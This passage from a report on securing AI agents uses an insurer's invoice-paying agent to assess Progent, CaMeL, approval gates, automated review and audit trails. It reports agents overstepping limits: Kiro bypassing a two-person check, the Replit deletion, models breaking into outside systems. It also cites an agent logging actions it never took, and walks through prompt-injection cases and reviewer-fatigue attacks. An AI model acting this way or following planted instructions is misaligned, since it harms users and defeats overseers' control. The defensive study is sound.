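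Each Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments (the details passed with a call, such as a recipient or an amount). The software first checks the rules that forbid a call, then those that allow it, and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, it can return an explanation to the agent, ask the user or end the task.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The first set of rules allows the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting, which take effect after approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient. One of the emails contains a planted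 instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. When the agent tries to follow it, the software blocks the attempt because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent then posts the summary.

The weak point is obvious, since the model that updates the rules also reads the planted instruction. Progent deals with this by treating tighter and looser rules differently. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that a set of rules $P$ allows. A proposed replacement $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

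$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

meaning that it allows nothing that the old rules did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, makes this comparison without a language model. Any other change needs approval. If the insurer used Progent, lowering the payment limit from €5,000 to €4,000 would be automatic. Lowering the limit while adding one new supplier would need approval, because at least one payment would become possible that was not possible before.

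Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, travel, chat and banking tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the system approved every request for looser rules, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule updates needed the reviewer's approval.

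An attack success rate of 1% is still too high for payments. If attempts were independent, a fraudster who sent 100 invoices would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The insurer should write its payment rules by hand. Hand-written rules also worked better in the tests, and on the second benchmark they reduced successful attacks to zero. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as a review that steers an agent towards one of several legitimate hotels. The version that users can add to a finished product without changing its code does not cover tools built into the agent.

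### CaMeL: keeping instructions and data apart

Progent lets the model read the planted instruction and then blocks the actions that would result from it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the instruction away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two language models.

The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program for the whole task. The quarantined model reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information the program needs, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source.

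For the insurer, the program might take each invoice in the queue, have the quarantined model extract the supplier number and amount, find the order, and pay the account on file if the invoice and order amounts match. A hidden instruction to pay a new account reaches only the quarantined model. It could make that model extract a wrong amount, but it could not add a step to the program, which is already written. The labels protect against the remaining danger of false data entering a legitimate step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who alters a recipient's address. The label shows that the address came from an untrusted document, so the interpreter can block the transfer.

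This design makes the agent less flexible, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies a basic limit in the design, which offers no solution when untrusted data sets out the required steps. An agent under CaMeL could not carry out the emailed to-do list from the Progent example unless somebody first decided to trust the email. Outside data can also still affect which of the program's existing steps are run. If the program pays matched invoices and queries the rest, a forger who knows an order number and amount can get a false invoice sent for payment.

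#### Several agents at once

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a team of agents can be unsafe even if CaMeL protects each one. The researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, which led the notification agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider as well. The first two agents had treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction.

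The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on data from a tool. The other carries the data, with its labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read it. The insurer can apply the same principle without the full system. If the reading agent passes on only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, and software rejects anything in the wrong format, a hidden sentence cannot reach the next agent.

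Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions with five models. They used a multi-agent version of AgentDojo to measure attacks, with 949 cases per model. They measured usefulness on AgentDojo's harmless tasks and on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. The table gives averages over the five models, with the maintenance tasks in the last two columns.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Fall in tasks completed, all five models | Fall for the two strongest models |
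|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | About 14 points |

Most of the drop in completed tasks comes from CaMeL itself, and the protection between agents adds little to it. The drop seems to shrink as models improve, presumably because better models write better plans. But the measured benefit shrinks too, since attacks on undefended models succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and in none against the newer GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks would probably succeed against GPT-5.5, and the Gray Swan contests, in which every model failed at least once, support this warning. Multi-CaMeL's advantage is that it does not rely on a model recognising an attack. Whether that is worth losing one task in seven depends on what a successful attack could do.

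*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of ten defences, found a similar result. CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of five models, whereas Progent reduced it by at most seven percentage points.

None of the 21 products that Wang, Li and Tian examined let users label data as trusted or untrusted, so the insurer probably could not have bought a system like CaMeL in April 2026. The insurer may not need one, because its invoices all follow the same path. A developer can write the program once, as conventional software, and use a language model only to read the documents. Invoices that do not fit would go to a clerk. This gives up much of what makes an agent attractive, but paying invoices requires little improvisation.

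### How limits fail

#### Permissions inherited from a person

Many office agents work through the account of the employee who starts them, because this takes one click to set up. The agent then receives all the access the employee has accumulated, including access she has forgotten about. Amazon's Kiro agent used an engineer's elevated access to bypass a two-person check. The employer had presumably granted that access partly because it trusted the engineer's judgement, which the agent did not inherit. The remedy is to allow an agent only what its own role and the employee's role both permit.

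#### Rules that are too broad

Rules tend to loosen over time. Wang, Li and Tian describe how users click "always allow" to stop repeated questions, and how each click permanently expands what the agent may do. The insurer could let such permissions lapse after 30 days unless somebody renews them.

Some rules are too broad from the start. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them. The software will still reliably enforce a bad rule. Language models cannot yet be depended on to write the rules instead. Wang, Li and Tian cite a system whose automatically written rules covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints.

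#### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Rules and reviewers that consider one request at a time can miss a harmful sequence. If the limit is €5,000 per payment, three payments of €4,000 can settle a false invoice for €12,000, unless the program also adds up the payments for each invoice and supplier. In the table above, changes of telephone number go to a clerk because even this routine-looking change can enable fraud. If an agent can change the number freely, a fraudster can first have it replaced and then request new bank details, and the clerk who telephones to check them will reach the fraudster. The clerk should confirm a new number by calling the old one.

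Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend CaMeL to check the order of steps. Since CaMeL's privileged model writes out its program in advance, other software can examine every path through that program before any tool runs. The insurer could require that

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{pay} \Rightarrow \text{account confirmed}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "on all paths, at every point". The software would reject any plan in which a payment could come before the confirmation, and would show the model the offending path so that it could try again. The method can also require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent closes every disputed invoice or passes it to a clerk.

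The researchers wrote seven such rules for an agent that responds to security alerts, and seven unsafe plans, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but not how often it would help.

CaMeLoT's strictness means that it also blocks some harmless tasks. In a test with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both CaMeLoT and CaMeL blocked 17 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, including six of the 16 banking tasks. One of the paper's sample rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. At the insurer, that rule would block every payment based on the amount in an invoice. The payment agent would have to take the amount from the approved order instead, which is better practice anyway. CaMeLoT also checks one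 plan at a time, so it would not connect a change of telephone number on Monday with a change of bank details on Thursday unless the rule program had a stored history of recent changes.

#### A boundary in the wrong place

A well-designed limit may not be in force where people think it is. Wang, Li and Tian report that the Replit deletion had a second cause besides the ignored freeze. The sandbox's settings were so broad that the agent could write to live systems during development work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet.

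Errors like these are easy to overlook because an agent that stays within its task never attempts the actions that should be blocked. The insurer can find them by using the agent's own account to attempt such actions, such as opening an outside website or paying one cent to an account that is not on file. It should repeat these tests after every change to the network, the tools or the rules.

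## Approving actions before they happen

The rule program checks the invoice agent's requests and refers some to a clerk, including every change of bank details and every first payment to a supplier. Each referral creates an approval gate, where an action waits until a person or an automated check allows it. The gate prevents harm only if the reviewer can tell a bad request from a good one and has time to do so. In several experiments from 2026, people let a large share of bad requests through.

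### Designing the request

A reviewer can approve a single action, a plan or a finished result. Approving single actions gives the tightest control, but it produces the most requests, and each one shows only a small part of the work. A plan shows more of what the agent is trying to do. For example, the invoice agent might propose to pay 40 invoices, query six and hold two. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently. An approved plan restrains the agent only if software checks each later step against it.

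A reviewer can approve a result only if it has not yet taken effect. For example, an agent could prepare an afternoon's payments as a batch for a clerk to release. Two payments of €4,000 to the same garage might each look normal alone, but they would stand out when listed together. However, the clerk could release all 40 payments in a batch with one click, so the clerk must be able to remove individual payments first.

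A fixed rule, a risk score, a second model or the agent itself can trigger a request for approval. The agent is the least reliable trigger, because if it has accepted a forged invoice, it has no reason to request approval. Fixed rules are easy to test, but a fraudster who learns that payments above €5,000 need approval can bill €4,900. Requiring approval for a few randomly chosen payments as well helps, because fraudsters can't predict which ones will be checked.

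Reviewers need more options than "yes" and "no". A clerk who doubts an invoice but can't prove anything needs to be able to hold it and ask the supplier for evidence. A refusal should freeze everything connected with the invoice, so that the agent cannot try to process it another way. Permanent permission should be narrow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that after repeated approvals for one recipient, the system could offer a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about new ones.

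The insurer must also decide what happens if nobody replies. If an action is hard to reverse, the agent should not take it without approval. A payment request, for example, would go to a deputy after perhaps two hours and expire at the end of the day. Without an expiry, a clerk who approves Friday's payment on Monday may rely on a supplier record that someone has since changed. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel before the action goes ahead. This would suit a change of postal address but not a payment, which would go ahead if the clerk was at lunch.

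### How much a reviewer can check

Checking all 1,000 of the day's payments at three minutes each takes 50 hours. Checking only the riskiest 60 takes ten hours, even at ten minutes each. If a clerk can review for six hours a day, the insurer needs nine clerks to check every payment and two to check the riskiest 60.

The selective check leaves 940 payments without a reviewer, so its value depends on how well the insurer picks the 60. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 payments are bad, that a three-minute check catches half of the bad payments it covers and that a ten-minute check catches 90%. Both catch rates are invented. Checking everything then catches five bad payments. If the riskiest 60 contain a share $s$ of the bad payments, the selective check catches $10 \times 0.9s$, which is more than five when

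$$s > \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.56.$$

A random sample of 60 payments would contain only 6% of the bad ones on average, so the selection has to be about nine times better than chance. This is difficult but possible if bad payments share features that software can detect, such as a new supplier, a recently changed account or an amount that is unusual for that supplier. For example, a €20,000 invoice is normal from a law firm but unusual from a windscreen repairer. Checking every payment above a fixed amount is a cruder method. If 200 payments a day exceed €5,000, checking each for ten minutes takes about 33 hours of work a day.

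Good selection also makes the clerks' job less dull. At the break-even point, about one in 11 of the payments they see is bad, compared with one in 100 when they check everything.

Reviewers need spare time as well, because requests arrive unevenly. In a simple model from queueing theory, with one clerk, random arrivals and checks of widely varying length, the average wait before a check begins is

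$$W = t\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $t$ is the average length of a check and $\rho$ is the share of the clerk's time that checks take up. With ten-minute checks, the wait is 40 minutes if the clerk is busy 80% of the time and over three hours at 95%. A garage can wait three hours for its money. The greater danger is that the clerk looks at the queue and starts rubber-stamping.

### How many bad requests people catch

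#### A dangerous command among routine ones

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which compared people with its own automated check. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

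The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more requests, but some of the fall may be because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than a clerk who will have to explain a missing €40,000. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far below the 90% in the insurer's calculation.

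#### Rules that people write in advance

People who tire of approval requests might do better to decide once, in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

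One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | User-written rules (35 people) |
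|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules cut the number of requests but weakened protection. After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. Neither the 14.5-point gap between the rules and automated review nor the time saved was statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

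Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision until the assistant requested approval, and they then tended to say yes. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. In the private information category, every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no necessary actions, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They could not have known beforehand that every action would be overreach, and "never" rules in other categories did block 11 necessary actions.

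It is unclear why people with rules approved so much. They saw a request only if they had chosen to be asked, so they may have been more permissive people. Some of the overreach was also fairly welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which large majorities in every group approved. Excluding that call, people with rules still approved 61% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 32% among people asked to approve each action.

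The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money at risk, so the percentages would not carry over to an accounts department. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so the insurer should not take a clerk's feeling of control as evidence that the gate works.

#### Finished work that looks right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a result. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks participants had to run. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

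In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but often the extra checking could not have revealed the problem. In one task, code meant to calculate a member's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, understood it in 30 and repaired the code in 26. They fixed the other two defects by different means.

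A clerk can make the same mistake with a garage's invoice. The clerk might confirm that it has a valid order number, a tax number and a correct total, but these checks would not reveal that the garage never did the repair.

Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, so longer checks would not necessarily have caught more defects. Feedback may help more. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could also explain the rise.

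Participants seemed to lose alertness quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. The overall catch rate is also uncertain, because it varied from 8% to 75% between tasks.

### What the reviewer sees

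A request for approval often shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could come from the insurer's accounts department. An agent is reconciling supplier invoices, and its user has told it that the external auditor may see only the totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

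The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
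| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction and showed the pending action as recorded by the software, rather than as described by the agent. It then connected the two, stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The reviewer could open the log entries behind each statement.

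Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by another 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the arrangement may not have affected unsafe approvals. It saved about five seconds per decision but did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

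For a change of bank details, the insurer's screen could show the old and new account numbers, the document containing the request, and the amount the insurer expects to pay that supplier over the next month, so that the clerk can see that the decision affects €80,000. The software must also carry out exactly what the clerk approved. If the agent can still change the amount or the recipient after approval, the insurer may send a payment the clerk never approved.

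Bad requests were far more common in these experiments than they would be at work. Half of the requests in the volunteer study were unsafe, and seven of 18 in Yan's study were overreach. Anthropic's testers, who saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, caught the smallest share of bad requests. The tasks differed too much to prove that rarity was the cause. But if one in 100 of the insurer's payments is bad, its clerks' situation is most like that of Anthropic's testers.

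### When more referrals make oversight worse

Extra referrals take attention away from the requests that a reviewer already has. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to examine when this makes the whole system less safe. It is not a human study. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by coding agents, many of them chosen because they are hard to judge, and combined fixed rules with a language model to score their risk. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first $C$ requests and then tires. At request number $\ell$, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

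$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr).$$

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. In this version, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system referred every action. Referring 64% of actions worked best, letting 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to refer was 72%.

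This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, and referring everything could still be best if reviewers tired only slightly. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they started at around 17% rather than 100%. Turan also labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous enough to need approval or a block, so the simulation's best referral rates are no guide for a payments department where nearly every action is harmless.

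The argument does not depend on that curve. Suppose the riskiest 60 payments contain six of the day's ten bad ones, and the clerks catch 90% of those, or 5.4 on average. A cautious manager then has them review the next 200 payments too, which contain one more bad payment, without adding staff. The time for each check falls from ten minutes to 2.3. If the catch rate drops to 70%, the clerks catch an average of 4.9 of the seven bad payments they see, fewer than before, even though they review more than four times as many payments.

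An attacker can exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones that exhausts the reviewer. Turan also simulated this attack. When the system referred 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. When it referred 26%, the attacker needed about 100 to have any chance. A fraudster could try the same on the insurer with dozens of slightly irregular invoices. The insurer could limit daily referrals per supplier and hold all invoices from any supplier that reaches the limit.

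### Review by a second model

Another AI model can examine each action before it runs, without tiring. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Claude Code automatically allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Most other actions go to a reviewing model, which first makes a quick decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

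The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so these cannot sway it toward a bad decision, or the documents the agent has read, so hidden instructions in them cannot reach it directly. But it also cannot determine where a detail came from. At the insurer, such a reviewer would be unable to determine whether an account number came from the supplier record or a forged PDF unless other software supplied that information.

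#### Error rates

Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode, which come from different tests and different versions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
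| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12% before improvements and 7% after |

The 17% miss rate is based on about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work has not given it permission to overwrite the work's history.

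Quick first answers alone missed only 6.6% of the overreach cases, but they blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. If the same rates applied to 1,000 good payments a day, the quick check would stop 85 and the full process four. If each stopped payment took a clerk ten minutes, the quick check would take up about 14 hours a day and the full process 40 minutes. The insurer might still want the stricter setting for new suppliers, where there are few payments and a mistake costs more.

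In the tester study, automated review blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that it had allowed. Together they would have caught 943 of 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for automated review alone. Sending everything to a hurried person after the automated check would therefore add almost nothing. A clerk who telephones the supplier could add more, because the call brings in information that neither the model nor the testers had.

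Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the automated review, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the models' own resistance to attack explains most of the result.

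Conventional software can also review actions automatically, without a language model. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new one. It caught 89.2% of 120 test violations and raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless cases. Blocking everything the monitor flagged cut the number of runs in which one agent did something unauthorised from 52 out of 120 to six. The number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100. At the same false alert rate, an organisation making 1,000 legitimate payments a day would get about 42 false alerts, which would take seven hours to check at ten minutes each.

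#### What remains for people

People still have to make decisions that depend on facts outside the system. For example, a model can't confirm from paperwork alone that a garage has changed banks. Wang, Li and Tian also point out that instructions are often too vague to establish what the user would accept, and a more capable model can't supply the missing information. They warn that an attacker who can deceive the agent may be able to deceive the reviewing model too. Hiding documents from the reviewer reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

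Hossain and colleagues built a monitor with a useful third answer, "unknown", for when the records are incomplete. In their test these cases were blocked, but they suggest sending them to a person and telling that person what evidence is missing. This is a better use of the person's time than rechecking requests that software has already settled.

Practice has moved quickly towards automated review. None of the 21 products in Wang, Li and Tian's April 2026 survey automatically checked actions against the user's intent. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams, though it still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Claude Code returns to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is available to ask, it ends the task, which is a sensible default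 for the invoice agent at night.

### Whether agents erode oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents does lasting damage to the reviewer. It builds on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The better an automated system works, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. A clerk who has spent two years approving an agent's work instead of matching invoices by hand may lose the ability to spot a false one.

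They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train an agent, tired reviewers reward it for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make later approvals even quicker.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws together other people's research. Much of that research is about people who write, code or make decisions with AI, and some of it is people's own accounts of losing concentration. It makes the decline plausible, but it does not show how fast a payment reviewer's skill would fade. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow and authorise as they happen. This difference makes adapting to agents harder, but people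 may still manage it.

The best evidence against a collapse comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 code changes a month per active developer, but the share of changes later undone did not rise.

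Human review became much thinner over the same period. The number of changes per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. The steady revert rate is therefore evidence that the company managed with less human review, but it is weak evidence of whether its reviewers stayed as sharp as before.

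Counting reverts also misses defects that nobody has found and code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure rules out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. Users also complain when approved code fails, which gives software a second check that payments often lack.

Some of the company's figures suggest that reviewers did not simply give up. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance.

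Thinner review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in code from 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the rest. Fewer comments might reflect cleaner code as well as less attention.

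The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with the reviewer's skill, while He and colleagues measured the output. Reviewers' skills could weaken for years while a company's results stayed steady, until a fault arose that only a practised reviewer would catch. Nobody has yet tested the skills of the same reviewers of agents over a long enough period to settle the question.

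### Design rules

The evidence supports these rules for the insurer's approval gate:

1. Start from the reviewers' hours. If two clerks can make 60 careful checks a day, the triggers should select about 60 payments, and any excess should wait or go to another trained clerk.
2. Let software settle what it can before a person sees the request. Permission limits should refuse clear violations, and an automated review should then look for actions that nobody asked for.
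3. Write standing rules that say yes or no wherever possible. "Ask" is worthwhile only if the reviewer can find out something that the rule's author did not know.
4. Show the original instruction, the exact action and its effect, using records that the agent cannot edit. The gain from supplying these facts is better established than the gain from any particular layout.
5. Ask for evidence that could prove the request wrong. For a change of bank details, the screen could hide the new account number until the clerk has telephoned the supplier and typed in the number the supplier reads out. Software would then compare the two. A tired clerk can click "approve" without thinking, but cannot guess an account number.

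The phone call has a sound rationale, but none of these experiments tested anything like it. The same is true of several measures that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, including regular breaks, rotation between tasks and practice without AI. They are easy enough to adopt anyway. For instance, processing ten invoices by hand every Monday would take a clerk little time and maintain the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also advise against assigning approvals to anyone who benefits from granting them. If the insurer pays its clerks a bonus for clearing the queue, they have a reason to approve requests without checking them. It should instead reward them for the errors they find and count a well-founded refusal as finished work.

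## Recording and monitoring what an agent does

The invoice agent takes 20,000 steps a day, and clerks see only the few dozen that reach the approval gate. For the rest, the insurer needs records to establish what the agent did and live monitoring to notice trouble in time to act. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) describes oversight as auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigation both fail without good records.

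### What an audit trail has to answer

An audit trail is a record from which someone can reconstruct an agent's actions and who authorised them. For any payment, an investigator should be able to answer four questions:

- What happened?
- On whose authority?
- With what information?
- Under which version of the model and the rules?

An ordinary payment log records what happened and which account made the request. That is usually enough when a clerk made the payment, because an investigator can ask the clerk why. A language model asked the same question will answer without any memory of the original run, so its answer may be plausible but wrong. Running the task again is also unreliable, because a model can respond differently to the same input and its developer may have withdrawn the old version. The log therefore has to include what the model produced at the time.

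Here is a sample record for one payment to a garage, with invented details. The document fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, so identical files have the same code.

| Field | Entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 48213; 10 March, 10:42:07 | What happened |
| Action and result | Pay €4,200 to supplier 2207, account ending 8841; the bank accepted | What happened |
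| Acting account | Payment agent, with a token valid until 10:55 | Authority |
| Permission | Rule 12: known supplier, matched order, up to €5,000 | Authority |
| Person behind the permission | Head of accounts payable, who approved rule 12 on 2 March; no clerk saw this payment | Authority |
| Source document | PDF from an email of 10 March; fingerprint ending 9c4e | Information |
| Values the reading agent extracted | Invoice 1043; €4,200; order 5520 | Information |
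| Facts the rule program looked up | Account matches version 7 of the supplier record; order 5520 has €9,000 left; no earlier payment for invoice 1043 | Information |
| Model versions | Reading agent: 15; payment agent: 14 | Version |
| Rules and instructions | Rule set 41; instructions 8 | Version |

In April, the garage phones to say it has received €4,200 twice. A search for the supplier and amount finds this entry and another from 3 March. Rule 12 permitted both payments, so neither was a clerk's mistake. Both entries have the same document fingerprint, which means the garage resent its invoice as a reminder and the agent paid it again.

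The rule program should have refused the second payment as a duplicate. But the invoice number is GB-1043 in the entry from 3 March and 1043 in the entry from a week later. Because the numbers differed, the program let the payment through. The number changed because the insurer replaced version 14 of the reading agent's model with version 15 on 9 March, and the new version leaves out the letters in front of an invoice number.

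The insurer now knows that the fault probably affects other suppliers too. It can search every payment since 9 March for repeated fingerprints, ask for the money back and add a rule that compares fingerprints as well as numbers. The rule should also compare the supplier, date and amount, because a rescanned copy would have a new fingerprint. Staff might have blamed the payment on a single misreading if the version field had been missing, and they could not easily have distinguished a reminder from a bill for a second repair without the fingerprint.

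The trail should include requests that the rule program refused, because repeated attempts to open a forbidden file are a warning sign even if they all fail. It should also include the screen a clerk saw when approving a step. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell whether the clerk overlooked a wrong account number or was never shown it.

### Protecting the record

The software that carries out an action should record it, not the agent that requested it, because the agent's record can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent that logged adding three items to a basket that contained only two. The user believed the log.

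The insurer's payment system should write the audit trail entry for each payment, and the rule program should write the entry for each permission or refusal. The agent's user account should not be able to add, change or delete entries. The agent can still keep notes, as long as the insurer stores them separately and labels them as the agent's version of events.

The storage should also be append-only, meaning that users can add entries but not edit or delete them. Staff correct a mistake by adding an entry that refers to the old one. Append-only storage stops the agent and most employees from tampering with the record, but an administrator with direct disk access may be able to get around it.

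#### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes such tampering visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, like the document fingerprint in the sample record. In a chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

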